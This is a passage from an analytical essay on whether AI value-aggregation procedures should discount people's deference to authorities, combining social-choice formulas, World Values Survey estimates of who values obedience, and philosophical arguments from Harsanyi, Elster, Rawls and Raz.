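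This matters for deference like Anna's. If Maria wants to fast because the priest says so, there may be no right answer. The research still shows that a procedure can't assume that having many followers makes an authority's view more likely to be correct.

### A formula for deference

People often defer partly. To allow for this, let *x*ᵢ be how strongly person *i* would prefer A to B if she thought only for herself, from −1 (strongly for B) to +1 (strongly for A). Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the share of her preference that she hands to person *j*, and let *d*ᵢ be the total she hands over, which is at most 1. Her final preference is

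*u*ᵢ = (1 − *d*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*u*ⱼ

The first part is what she keeps for her own view, and the second is her mix of other people's final preferences. If *W* is the matrix of all the deference weights, *D* the diagonal matrix of the totals and *I* the identity matrix, the equations for everyone together are

*u* = (*I* − *D*)*x* + *Wu*, which gives *u* = (*I* − *W*)⁻¹(*I* − *D*)*x*

With more than two options, the same calculation works on people's scores for each option. A follower whose obedience has limits needs a separate weight for each kind of issue, and that weight is zero where she would refuse to obey.

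The formula works as if each person held a token. She either keeps it or passes it on, with probabilities equal to her weights, and whoever receives it does the same. A kept token counts for the view of the person who kept it. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) uses a similar process, called an absorbing Markov chain, to combine several answers from a language model. It treats groups of answers as voters that can split their trust among one another.

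The equations have a unique solution exactly when every token must eventually stop, which requires everyone's chain of deference to lead to someone who keeps some weight on her own view. In the example, the leader ends up with 21 tokens, the followers with none, and the other 79 people with one each. The total is still 100, so deference has moved influence from the followers to the leader without adding any.

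*Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) studies a closely related equation for people who care about one another's happiness. As in Dworkin's sum without a budget, caring about someone else adds to a person's own satisfaction instead of using up part of it. If two people give each other weights *a* and *b*, the determinant of the matrix is 1 − *ab*. When both weights are 1, the determinant is zero and the equation has no unique solution.

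### People who defer to each other

Suppose a husband wants whatever his wife wants, and she wants whatever he wants. Their wishes require them to agree but don't determine whether they both prefer A or both prefer B.

The same thing can happen with a leader. Suppose the leader in the example wants only what her followers want. Her vote and their 20 votes then have no content, and A wins by 45 to 34. But if she keeps 1% of the weight for her own preference for B, the formula has a unique solution in which all 21 people fully support B, because every token that enters the loop eventually stops with her. B then wins by 55 to 45. The outcome depends on a tiny weight that nobody could measure reliably in a real person.

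An AI system designed to pursue whatever people want could create a loop like this if many people wanted whatever the system recommended. Any slight leaning in its recommendations would then count as the wish of everyone who deferred to it.

Liquid democracy also has loops, called delegation cycles, but its supporters worry about them less. In Votiverse, everyone in a cycle counts as abstaining unless one of them votes directly, which breaks the cycle. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) argues that cycles are harmless and can be useful. If two friends delegate to each other and one forgets to vote, the other's vote covers both. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026) finds that rational users who set default delegations for a long series of decisions will naturally form cycles.

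This works because each friend has a view of her own to vote for, which the husband and wife don't. Treating the couple as abstaining would also exclude the views of anyone who defers to either of them. *Liquid Democracy* (2016) makes this objection to ignoring cycles, since a single loop can remove the opinions of everyone connected to it.

One solution is ranked delegation, which lets a person name a second choice in case her first doesn't lead to a vote. Another is to let people split their votes. Köppe, Koutecký and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fine-Grained Liquid Democracy for Cumulative Ballots* that, for several versions of split delegation, everyone's instructions can always be resolved in at least one way. But the husband and wife's instructions can be resolved in many ways, so someone would still have to choose one.

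Loops can also sustain a preference that nobody likes. Schick (1972), in *Democracy and Interdependent Preferences*, describes the parades that used to block traffic on New York's Fifth Avenue on minor holidays. People grumbled but accepted the parades because they thought other New Yorkers approved, and much of that approval was itself grudging acceptance. When the city dropped the weekday parades, people were pleased. Schick concluded that a democratic procedure should consider both what people prefer now and what they would prefer if others' preferences were different.

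He also thought that a preference based on a mistake about what others want has a weak claim to count. A would win an ordinary ballot 51 to 49 if six of the 20 followers wrongly believed that the leader favored A. B would win 55 to 45 under a procedure that corrected their mistake.

### How an authority could steer the result

The discussion so far assumes that the leader says what she really wants. If her followers do whatever she commands, and she knows how the procedure works, she may get an outcome she prefers by commanding something else.

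In a majority vote between two plans, a commander who wants plan B can do no better than tell her followers to support it. With more options, she may gain by telling them to misstate their preferences. Schick gives an example, which he uses for another purpose, with ten options and 101 voters. Fifty-one voters rank option P first, and the other 50 rank Q first and P second. Suppose a first place earns nine points, a second place eight, and so on down to zero. If one of P's supporters ranks Q last and the rest rank it second, P wins by 859 points to 850. But if the other 50 voters follow a commander who wants Q and tells them to rank P last, P falls to 459 points and Q wins, although 51 of the 101 voters still prefer P. Any group of voters could try this, but a commander can coordinate it with a single instruction.

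If the rule counts strength of preference, a leader can tell her followers to report strong preferences. Suppose all 100 people have 100 points to spend across all issues, and normally put 10 on the choice between A and B. If the leader tells her followers to put 30 on B, it gets 950 points to A's 450. Her followers then have fewer points left for other issues, which limits how often she can do this, but a rule without a budget has no such limit.

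A discount would give her a reason to disguise her followers' deference. She could tell them to say they prefer B because it is cheaper. A procedure that relied on what people say would miss this, but a good enough extrapolation would not. She might then try to make them sincerely prefer B, through years of teaching if necessary. If she succeeded, they would no longer be deferring, and she could no longer move their votes by changing her mind.

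One defense is to count only what the leader wanted before anyone knew about the procedure. That removes much of the incentive to act strategically, but it wouldn't suit followers who want to obey whatever she says next.

### Voting, adding and bargaining

The effect of partial deference depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose each follower puts 55% of the weight on the leader's view and 45% on her own. In a majority vote, all 20 choose B, including the 12 who would choose A for themselves, and B wins by 55 votes to 45. If the weight on the leader were 45%, their deference would have no effect on the vote, and A would win by 57 to 43. A small change in deference can therefore change the vote a lot. The result changes gradually if the procedure instead adds up the scores from the formula. At 55%, those 12 followers add very little to B's score and A wins narrowly. B overtakes A once the weight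 on the leader passes about 58%.

A vote also doesn't show who is deferring, since a ballot for B looks the same whether it comes from a follower or from someone who has studied the plans. Hart reported in a 1979 essay, reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992), that Dworkin thought it would often be impossible to tell how much of a majority vote came from external preferences.

The outcome of bargaining depends heavily on which groups have their own seat. Suppose the A supporters, the B supporters and the followers are three groups dividing a fund between the two plans, and nobody gets anything unless they all agree. A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the division that maximizes the product of the groups' gains. If the followers have their own seat and gain whenever the leader's side, B, does, plan A gets a third of the fund. If they share a seat with the B supporters,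 A gets half. Weighting each group by its size would give A 45% either way, so the leader would gain nothing from having her followers seated separately.

The followers also have nothing to trade. They will accept any deal the leader accepts. If she tells them to refuse every compromise, she can truthfully say that the talks will fail unless her side gets more.

Leaving the choice of rule to an AI system wouldn't make the result predictable. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested what language models do when they can choose how to combine a group's preferences. Claude and Qwen shifted toward results consistent with adding up everyone's ratings, while GPT shifted away from them in one experiment and hardly changed in another. The results also varied when the researchers reran the same preferences or presented them differently.

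## How much of what people value would a discount override?

Imagine a village of 100 people who each have 100 points to spread over everything they care about. Thirty of them put 10 points on doing what the priest says, and a discount removes those points. It affects 30% of the villagers but removes only 3% of the points. It may change none of the village's decisions if the priest usually wants what most people want anyway, or many if the village is evenly split and he always takes the same side.

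No survey has measured any of these three quantities worldwide, so we can only estimate them from published survey answers, population figures and some guesses.

### Three formulas

For each country *i*, let *s*ᵢ be its share of the total population and *p*ᵢ the share of its people who hold the preference that the discount reduces. Let *v*ᵢ be the average share of their total weight that those people give to it, and let *k* be the strength of the discount, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Then

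People affected = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Weight removed = *k* Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

A half discount therefore affects as many people as a full one but removes half as much weight. The estimates below are for a full discount.

The number of decisions changed depends on how often the reduced preference is decisive. For each decision, let *m* be the winner's lead as a share of all the weight, and let *n* be how much more deferential weight the winner has than the loser. The discount changes the result if *kn* is greater than *m*, so

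Decisions changed = the share of decisions in which *kn* > *m*

In the example of the leader with 20 followers, *n* is 20 and *m* is 10, so a full discount reverses the result. This formula applies when the procedure drops the followers' deference. If the procedure replaces it with what they would have chosen themselves, the lead can shift by up to twice as much.

### How many people value obedience?

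The share of people who choose obedience as an important quality for children is the most widely available stand-in for *p*ᵢ. The 24 countries in King's College London's report have about 3.78 billion people, based on 2026 populations such as those in Worldometer's *most populous countries*. Nigeria, for example, has 242 million people, and 58% of its respondents chose obedience, so it contributes 141 million. All 24 countries contribute about 836 million, or 22% of their combined population.

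| Countries included | Chose obedience |
|---|---|
| 24 countries, counted equally | 25.9% |
| 24 countries, weighted by population | 22.1% |
| The same, without China | 31.7% |
| 24 countries and India, weighted | 31.6% |
| 24 countries, India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, weighted | 32.5% |

China has more than a third of the people in the 24 countries, and only 6% of its respondents chose obedience. India has slightly more people than China, and 55.9% of its respondents chose obedience, so adding India cancels out China's effect. The Indian figure is from 2006, but the World Values Survey had found a similar share, 55.7%, in 2001.

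The 28 countries in the last row have about 70% of the world's people, so 32% is a better global estimate than 22%, though it is probably a little too high. The older South Asian surveys used slightly different lists of qualities, and support for obedience may have fallen since then. The calculation also counts children as if they would answer like adults. About half of Nigerians are under 18, compared with about a fifth of Chinese people, so weighting countries by adult population alone would lower the estimate to roughly 31%.

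An older result is similar. *Children qualities*, a page in the International Household Survey Network's catalog of survey data, shows that 35.4% of 77,818 people chose obedience in the 1995–98 wave. That figure isn't weighted by population, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

### How much weight do they give it?

People could choose up to five qualities, so we can treat each choice as a share of that person's weight. In Nigeria, 58% of people chose obedience. The percentages for all eleven qualities add up to 492%, so obedience received 11.8% of the choices there. Across all 24 countries, weighted by population, it received 4.6%. Adding India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia raises this to about 6.6%, assuming people there chose five qualities each.

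This assumes that a person cares equally about each of her choices and about nothing else, so someone who chose obedience gives it about 20 of her 100 points.

That is probably too many points for most people, because a list of qualities for children leaves out much of what adults value. In IHSN's *WV6_Results*, the official tables for the 2012 survey in India, 95% of people said family was very important in their lives and 77% said the same of work. If the qualities on the list account for half of what a person cares about, obedience gets 10 points, and the weight removed falls to about 3%.

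For other people, 20 points may be too few. World Values Survey interviewers have also asked whether thrift, obedience, determination or religious faith is the most important quality for a child to learn. In IHSN's *what children should learn 1*, which pools answers from 71,597 people, 27% chose obedience. That is slightly more than the 25% expected by chance, so many people who value obedience don't put it last. But the short list leaves out good manners, tolerance and responsibility, which are usually more popular than obedience, so fewer than 27% would put obedience first on the full list.

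The answers to this question also varied a lot within South Asia. According to IHSN, 42.4% of Indians put obedience first in 1995, but only 8.9% of people in Bangladesh did the next year. Only two of the 1,949 Indian respondents chose religious faith, so interviewers may not have offered it properly, which would have left more people to choose obedience.

The number of choices matters too. When Gallup let people choose three qualities from seven, obedience got 24% of the choices in Pakistan and 20% in Morocco, compared with about 10% and 7% in the World Values Survey. But in Iran it got about 7% in both surveys, so we can't correct for the format by multiplying every country's figure by the same number.

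### Three readings of the discount

How much a discount would override also depends on which preferences it covers. A broad version would discount every wish for people to respect authority. A middle version would discount the value people place on obedience. A narrow version would apply only to people who both value obedience and think people should follow orders they disagree with. The table gives estimates for all three, and one for unlimited deference.

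| Reading | People affected | Weight removed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: respect for authority | More than half in many countries | 0.6% to 10% | 60% of people hold it and give it 1 to 17 points |
| Middle: valuing obedience | 32% | 6.6% | Choosing obedience for children shows that a person values it, and each choice has equal weight |
| Narrow: valuing obedience and following orders one disagrees with | 12% | 2.4% | The two answers are nearly independent, and obedience gets 20 points |
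| Unlimited deference | 1.6% | 0.3% | 5% of the people in the middle reading would obey any order, and obedience gets 20 points |

The broad reading covers most people even in some countries where people care less about authority than elsewhere. New Zealand has the second-lowest authority score of the 19 nations that Atari and colleagues studied, but if scores there follow a bell curve, about 71% of New Zealanders score above the midpoint. How much weight they give to authority is mostly a guess. A person who divided 100 points equally among the six moral foundations would give authority about 17. Someone who only wants more politeness may give it closer to one.

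A discount this broad would mostly remove preferences that have little to do with obeying commands, such as the wish to keep a harvest festival.

The middle reading leaves out traditions and manners, but it still depends heavily on which authority a survey asks about. Pew Research Center's *How Indians View Gender Roles in Families and Society* describes a survey of 29,999 Indian adults. About nine in ten agreed that a wife must always obey her husband, according to The Swaddle's *9 in 10 Indians Believe Wife Must Always 'Obey' Husband*. Using 90% for India instead of 55.9% would make the middle reading cover 41% of people in the 28 countries. But a husband who agrees wants his wife to obey him, so he isn't deferring to anyone. A rule about deference would have to separate his preference from that of a wife who wants to obey.

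The narrow reading comes from multiplying two shares. About 32% of people chose obedience, and 35.4% of the pooled World Values Survey answers about work favored following instructions. If the two answers were independent, 11.5% of people would give both. Campante and Chor found a very weak correlation between the two answers, which raises the overlap to about 12%. For the 24 countries alone, the overlap is 8% or 9%.

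Independence matters a great deal here because the overlap could in principle be anything from zero to 32%. If we also count everyone who said "it depends", the narrow reading covers about 19% of people.

Of the three readings, the narrow one is closest to content-independent deference, but it still counts people whose deference is derived and misses those who defer only to a priest or a book. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and no survey shows which is larger.

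Unlimited deference must be rarer still, at an estimated 1.6% of people. This assumes the earlier guess that about 5% of deferential people would obey any order. The range for that guess, 1% to 20%, gives between 0.3% and 6.5% of people.

### How many decisions would change?

We can't tell from the weight removed how many decisions would change. Suppose the middle reading is right, all of its 6.6% of the weight is on the same side of every decision, and without it every result for that side, from total defeat to total victory, is equally likely. The weight then changes the outcome only when that side would otherwise lose by less than 6.6 points, which happens in about 3.5% of decisions.

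The discount matters much more when decisions are close. Suppose that, without the deferential weight, neither side ever leads by more than 10 points and every lead within that range is equally likely. The discount then changes 33% of decisions, although it removes the same weight.

Authorities also disagree with one another, so much of their followers' weight cancels out. For example, one priest's followers may want a new road while another's oppose it. If 60% of the deferential weight is on one side and 40% on the other, the difference is 1.3% of all the weight. The discount then changes about 0.7% of decisions when all results are equally likely, or 6.6% when all decisions are close.

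Deferential weight is also unlikely to be spread evenly over every issue. A priest may give instructions about marriage and fasting but not about sewers. Suppose the issues on which authorities give instructions carry a fifth of everyone's weight. The 6.6% would then be a third of the weight on those issues and none on the rest. If all of it were on one side and every split of the remaining weight were equally likely, the discount would change about a quarter of the decisions on those issues.

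These examples range from less than 1% of decisions to a third, and nobody knows which is most realistic, because the surveys don't measure what people's authorities want or how evenly people are split on the questions an aggregate would have to settle. The examples also assume that the procedure adds up weight instead of taking a majority vote or letting groups bargain.

### How far off could the estimates be?

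The table shows how the middle reading changes when we alter one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | People affected | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 32% | 6.6% |
| Only 40% of Indians value obedience | 28% | 5.8% |
| A quarter of those who chose obedience face to face only gave the expected answer | 25% | 5.0% |
| In the rest of the world, 20% value obedience | 29% | 5.8% |
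| In the rest of the world, 55% value obedience | 39% | 7.9% |
| People who value obedience give it 2 points | 32% | 0.6% |
| People who value obedience give it 30 points | 32% | 9.7% |

Social pressure could affect the survey answers in either direction. According to GESIS, most of the 28 countries in the latest wave used face-to-face interviews. If a quarter of the people who chose obedience in those interviews were only being agreeable, the share affected falls to 25%. People in Japan or China may instead be reluctant to admit that they value obedience. But even if the true shares there were twice what the survey found, the 28-country figure would rise by only 1.5 points.

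Some people also tend to say yes to whatever an interviewer offers. In the unreliable 2012 survey of India, the average person named more than nine of the eleven qualities. Using its figure for obedience would raise the share of people affected in the 28 countries to 41%, but would hardly change the weight removed, because obedience got 9.7% of the choices in 2012 and about 11% in 2006. Part of this stability is automatic, since each quality gets 9.1% of the choices when people name all eleven. Still, an estimate of weight should reflect that someone who names every quality hasn't said obedience matters more to her than the others.

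More recent data from India would do the most to improve the estimate of how many people a discount would affect, because every 10-point change in India's share changes the 28-country figure by 2.5 points. The countries outside the 28 have about 2.5 billion people in total, and the largest, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has 116 million.

The most important missing number for estimating how much weight a discount would remove is the share people give to obedience. Raising that share from 2 points out of 100 to 30 makes the weight removed fifteen times as large, and no change to the list of countries has nearly as large an effect. To measure it, researchers could ask people to divide 100 points among their family's safety, their freedom, doing what their chosen authority says, and the other things they care about. The people who defer most might be the hardest to score. If Maria wants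 whatever her priest wants on every question, almost all of her weight depends on him.

If most of the people counted under the narrow reading defer as Anna does, the true figure for content-independent deference could be far below 12%, and that error could matter as much as any other in the table.

### Who would bear the cost?

Under the middle reading, the discount would affect countries very unevenly. The table compares Nigeria, Mexico and Egypt, where obedience is popular, with Sweden, China and Japan, where few people choose it, and adds India because of its size. The last two columns give each country's share of the 28 countries' total population and of the total weight the discount would remove across them.

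| Country | People affected | Weight removed within the country | Share of population | Share of all weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 58% | 11.8% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| Mexico | 57% | 11.4% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Egypt | 56% | 10.5% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| India | 56% | 11.2% | 25.3% | 42.9% |
| Sweden | 7% | 1.4% | 0.2% | Less than 0.1% |
| China | 6% | 1.2% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Japan | 3% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

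Nigerians would lose about 19 times as large a share of their weight as Japanese people would. India and China have similar populations, but India would account for nearly ten times as much of the total loss.

A small global average can hide these differences because it combines very large losses, such as those in Lagos, with very small ones. For the original 24 countries, the discount would remove only 4.6% of the weight, mainly because more than a third of the people are Chinese and would lose almost nothing.

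National averages also hide differences between people. In Nigeria, the 58% who chose obedience would each lose about a fifth of their weight in the aggregate, while the other 42% would lose nothing. Many of that 58% probably have little schooling, since people with little schooling are more likely to value obedience in children.

Discounting a value can also reduce the overall influence of the people who hold it. If people can't reassign the points they lose, the average Nigerian has about 88 points left and the average Japanese person more than 99. Nine Nigerians then have about as much influence as eight Japanese people on every question, including those unrelated to obedience. If people can reassign the points, Nigerians keep their overall influence but still can't use it for a value that many of them chose.

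Under the narrow reading, the discount would affect fewer people in every country, but the share would still vary widely between countries. If the two answers are independent within each country, the narrow reading covers about 28% of Egyptians, 25% of Indians and 8% of Indonesians. It can't cover more than 3% of Japanese people, whatever they would say about work, because only 3% chose obedience.

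The gap between countries may also be growing. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a study of World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2022, put answers to different questions on a common scale and found that national averages had grown further apart on 27 of 40 values. Support for obedience has recently risen in Egypt and fallen in Poland and Russia, which fits this pattern.

Population growth could increase the global figure even if nobody changes their mind. Nigeria's population is growing by about 2% a year, while Japan's and China's are shrinking. INED's *Projections by countries*, a French research institute's table of United Nations figures, projects that Ghana, where obedience is very popular, will grow from 35 million people in 2025 to 68 million in 2100, while the world's population grows by about 24%. If designers set a discount using today's population, it could therefore override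 a larger share of what people value later, unless younger Nigerians and Ghanaians care less about obedience than their parents do.

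## Is discounting deference justified, and what are the alternatives?

Anyone who proposes to discount deference has to explain what is wrong with the wish to obey, and why giving it less weight is better than the alternatives.

### Laundering preferences

Few people think that every want should count. Suppose an official could feed a starving man or let a sadist torture someone, and either would add the same amount of satisfaction. If only the total matters, she has no reason to prefer feeding the man. Some philosophers respond by adding rights that no amount of satisfaction can override. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, thinks this gives up on preferences too soon. He would first "launder" them by examining the reasons behind each want and leaving out wants that don't deserve respect. As Chang notes, Goodin holds that people's reasons for wanting something are still information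 about what they want, so the procedure remains based on preferences.

That allows a designer to examine what lies behind Maria's wish to obey her priest, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with what the designer found.

In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi argues for excluding some preferences. He believes that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for him. He would correct them for false beliefs and poor reasoning, much as extrapolation does, and then leave out "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" even if they remained after the correction. He holds that people's duties to one another rest on goodwill, and that goodwill toward one man can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite.

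Most deference passes this test easily. Maria's wish to fast on Fridays harms nobody and involves no ill will. If her priest ordered her to injure a neighbor, she might want to obey without feeling any malice, but goodwill toward her would still give nobody a reason to help, because the neighbor would be hurt. A filter for harmful wishes would remove that wish and keep her wish to fast, so the comparison with malice doesn't support discounting deference in general.

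It also doesn't support a partial discount. Chang points out that if hatred is merely given less weight, enough of it can still outweigh the harm to its victim. Suppose a persecuted man would lose 100 units of satisfaction, each person who hates him would gain one, and the procedure counts hatred at a tenth of its strength. The procedure would still favor persecuting him if more than 1,000 people hated him. A partial discount therefore makes sense only for a wish that is partly respectable, and nobody would describe sadism that way.

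### Preferences shaped by pressure

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. A procedure based only on what the fox wanted would count going without them as no loss to him. The philosopher Jon Elster, writing in Sen and Williams's volume, calls such wants adaptive preferences and asks why they should guide collective choices when a lack of options produced them.

He thinks people who can't escape a ruler may find their frustration so hard to bear that they come to glorify the ruler. Their wish to submit is then a result of having submitted. Sen and Williams add that someone living under a harsh regime may lack the courage to want freedom.

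This is a better argument for a discount than the comparison with malice, because it explains how a person's sincere wish could be a poor guide to what is good for them. But it applies only to some deferential people, and Elster suggests ways to tell which. If a woman knows she is free to obey or not, a lack of alternatives can't be what makes her want to obey. A lawyer who enters a convent at 40 passes this test, while a girl whose parents married her at 15 to a man she must obey probably doesn't.

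Elster also tentatively suggests looking for reversed preferences. Suppose a woman prefers running a shop to keeping house under her husband's orders, until a new law bars women from trade. If she becomes indifferent between the two, she may have adjusted sensibly. If she now prefers keeping house, Elster would suspect that the law changed her preference without her choosing it. Neither test is complete, because a wish that passes may still have come from some other doubtful source, such as years of indoctrination. Answers to the World Values Survey's questions about obedience don't show whether a respondent is like the lawyer or like the girl.

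Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, also holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. She instead defends a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do. In her wider work, she leaves it to each person whether to use them. For example, someone with plenty of food can choose to fast, which a starving person cannot. For Maria, this would mean ensuring that she could leave her parish, earn a living and vote, and then respecting her decision to obey. This approach supports giving people more options, and it leaves little reason to discount what they choose once they have them.

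Discounting deference could sometimes worsen the injustice that produced it. If a regime has taught its subjects to want nothing for themselves, giving their values less weight leaves them with even less say than the people who taught them. Replacing their current wishes with what they would have wanted under better conditions avoids this problem, but only if someone can work out what they would have wanted.

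Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences formed in response to limited options are fully rational and worth pursuing. A man who loses his sight and comes to love music has adapted, but that is no reason to give his love of music less weight. The same could be true of someone who grew up in a strict village and came to love its way of life.

### A wish with no content of its own

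Another argument for the discount is that Maria wants whatever her priest wants, so until he speaks, there is no outcome an aggregate could favor to satisfy her wish.

Many ordinary wishes also depend on what someone else chooses. A father may want his daughter to have whatever kind of wedding she chooses, and once she has chosen, a caterer can satisfy them both. The argument succeeds only when the wish never gets any content, for instance because the priest has died or because two people defer to each other. The procedure can then treat the wish as an abstention, which leaves nothing to discount.

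Extrapolation creates a harder problem. If the procedure works out what the priest would think with better information, it needs a rule for whether Maria follows the actual priest or the better-informed one. Suppose the better-informed priest would drop the Friday fast. Anna, who follows the priest for his good advice, would want that version's advice. Maria may answer that her priest is the man who speaks on Sundays, and that she never promised to obey a better-informed version of him.

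### Whose idea of autonomy?

Some philosophers think people shouldn't hand over their judgment at all. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) examines Robert Paul Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. If Wolff is right and people have a duty to decide for themselves, discounting deference only means not helping them neglect that duty.

But this idea of how to live is disputed, so a procedure cannot assume it and stay neutral between Maria and her critics. Cocking (2025), in *Authority, Being Educible, and the Obedience Fallacy*, argues that openness to authority is what allows people to learn, form reasons and pursue value. Even a determined freethinker began by trusting somebody. Wolff's defenders can reply that a child's trust in her teachers should give way to her own judgment as she grows up, so Cocking's argument supports Anna's kind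 of deference more than Maria's.

A calculation can include an ideal of autonomy without anyone stating it as an ideal. Harsanyi adds a bonus, V, for free personal choice. If the best available outcome is worth 100 and V is 5, a person may choose any option worth at least 95. Harsanyi assumes that V is positive because people like to choose for themselves. Maria might put V at zero or below on questions she leaves to her priest, and a procedure that gave everyone the same positive V would count free choice as a benefit to her even where she doesn't want it.

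Critics also object that a discount would fall mainly on religious and non-Western people. The survey evidence supports a weaker version of this claim, because while Nigerians would lose far more than Swedes, Spaniards would also lose far more than people in China.

An uneven effect doesn't by itself make a rule unfair. Ignoring malice affects malicious people more than anyone else, and that is no reason to count it. But a rule with uneven effects does need better evidence, especially when the people who write it would hardly be affected. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and few people in either country choose obedience. A crude discount would also mistake many people like Anna for people like Maria, mostly in places where obedience is popular.

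### Terms that believers could accept

John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people in a free society will keep disagreeing about God and the good life even when they all reason carefully, which he called reasonable pluralism. He therefore thought the basic terms of political life should be ones that reasonable citizens can accept whatever their religion or philosophy. He avoided basing those terms on the ideal of personal autonomy in Kant and Mill because many religious believers reject it.

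A designer would fail Rawls's test by telling a nun that her wishes count for half because self-direction is the better way to live. The test is for constitutions, but its demand for acceptable terms also seems to apply to an AI system that acts on an aggregate of values, since such a system could affect people's lives at least as much.

Rawls does limit what believers can demand of others, though. His reasonable citizens offer one another fair terms and keep to them. His view protects Maria's own fast, but if she wanted the law to make the whole town fast, she would have to give reasons that people outside her church could accept, and her priest's word wouldn't be one.

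### The monk's vow

People sometimes choose obedience after careful reflection. The Rule of St. Benedict, which has governed monasteries since the sixth century, requires monks to carry out the abbot's commands at once and to bear even unjust ones patiently. The philosopher Thomas May compares such a monk to a voluntary slave, who may choose to enter slavery but then stops directing his own actions.

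Zagzebski (2010) answers in *The Rule of St. Benedict and Modern Liberal Authority* that everyone controls some of their acts directly and others indirectly. A monk gives up direct control of matters he considers trivial, such as when to get up and what to eat, because he thinks this will help him live the life he already wanted. He can also leave at almost any time, and Benedict would let him come back up to three times.

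Zagzebski's monk obeys to achieve a further end, which makes him more like Anna than Maria. Another monk might think that obeying is itself a way of being like Christ, and want to obey for that reason even if it brought him nothing else. He may have thought about it for as many years as the first monk. A discount justified by the value of reflective choice should not apply to either monk, but a discount on content-independent deference might reduce the weight given to the second monk's wish to obey.

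### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers a more careful way to sort deference. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- People act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they rely on their own judgment.
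- On the matter in question, acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority tries to base its orders on the reasons that already apply to those people.

Raz argues that when these conditions hold, people should follow the order without weighing it case by case. Suppose Anna's priest is right about 90% of quarrels and she is right about 60%, and she can't tell in advance which ones he will get wrong. She can expect to be right in 90 out of 100 quarrels if she always follows him, but in only 84 if she relies on her own judgment in 20 of them.

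Raz set out conditions for when people ought to obey. He didn't propose them as a rule for weighing people's wishes, but a designer could use them as a filter. Anna's deference would pass only while the priest gives good guidance, which is what she wants anyway. Maria's would pass for just as long, but the filter would remove Maria's wish to keep obeying him after he proves a poor guide.

The second condition would also exclude some good advice. A father might choose a better husband for his daughter than she would, and she might want him to. Raz gives special importance to people making their own lives, so he could still think the decision should be hers. Anyone who adopted his filter would therefore also adopt some of the ideal of autonomy that critics of the discount object to.

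### A believer who rejects the description

Suppose Maria objects that this doesn't describe her, because her aim in obeying the priest isn't to act better on her own reasons.

Kirby shows that Raz's writings support two answers to whether Maria's opinion of the priest's guidance matters. In some places, Raz says that an authority must be knowable to the people under it, which suggests that they need good grounds to believe it meets the conditions for authority. Elsewhere, he says that a government with sound principles has authority even over citizens who mistakenly reject them. Maria's own explanation doesn't justify her deference under either view. If belief is necessary, her deference is unjustified when she has no opinion about whether the priest guides her well, even if he guides her superbly. If it isn't, her deference is justified whenever his guidance is good, whatever her explanation.

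Maria might have a better reply. *Divine authority and the virtue of religion* (Dahm, 2019) uses Thomas Aquinas's work to argue that God's excellence deserves honor, and that honoring a ruler requires obeying him. If Maria believes this, and believes that the priest speaks for God, she can say she already has a reason to obey, because she owes obedience. Zagzebski accepts that Raz's principle could justify a religious authority that helps someone fulfill her duties to God. Maria would then pass the filter, and so would almost anyone else who sincerely thinks obedience is a duty.

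Raz would resist this, because he thinks reasons are facts that people can be wrong about. A woman who believes she owes obedience to God has that reason to obey only if she does owe it. A procedure that applied the filter would therefore have to settle whether God exists and what people owe him.

Religious philosophers disagree on this. Murphy (2018), in *An Essay on Divine Authority*, disputes the common view that if God exists, people must be bound to obey him. As Pruss (2007) explains the argument, God would command only what people have reason to do, but it doesn't follow that his command must be one of their reasons for doing it. Anna and Maria differ in a similar way, and an aggregation procedure is poorly suited to deciding which of them has the better theology.

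### What else could an aggregate do with deference?

The table compares several ways to handle Maria's wishes without a general discount, using as examples two wishes she might have because of something her priest said.

| Approach | To fast herself | To make the whole town fast |
|---|---|---|
| General discount | Counts for less | Counts for less |
| Ask for her reasons | Depends on her reasons | Depends on her reasons |
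| Honor deference only in her own life | Counts in full | Doesn't count |
| Moral parliament or bargaining | Her tradition's delegates defend it | Her tradition's delegates can bargain for it |
| Local self-government | She fasts | Her parish can adopt it for its own members |

Asking people why they defer would settle many cases. If Maria says that the priest is usually right, the procedure can count the benefits she hopes to gain from his advice. If she says that her family would reject her for disobeying, it can count her wish to keep her family. But she may give no further reason, and the procedure then needs another rule for any deference her reasons don't explain. Questioning also favors people who can explain themselves well, and a skilled interviewer could talk her into a reason she doesn't have. Asking for reasons also won't end most religious disagreements. Kirby observes that long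 inquiry into questions such as abortion and animal rights has only entrenched the two sides.

Honoring people's deference only in decisions about their own lives fits Rawls's view and removes much of the extra influence a leader with many followers would otherwise have. When a plan affects everyone, the followers could still vote for whatever they would choose themselves.

This rule has two weaknesses. First, it singles out obedient people if everyone else's wishes about how others should live still count. Dworkin would exclude all such wishes, but Chang points out that Dworkin's reasoning would also exclude preferences based on theories of justice like Rawls's. Second, people's choices about their own lives often shape how others live. A father who raises his children to obey the priest because the priest told him to is living by his faith, but he is also deciding how his children will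 live.

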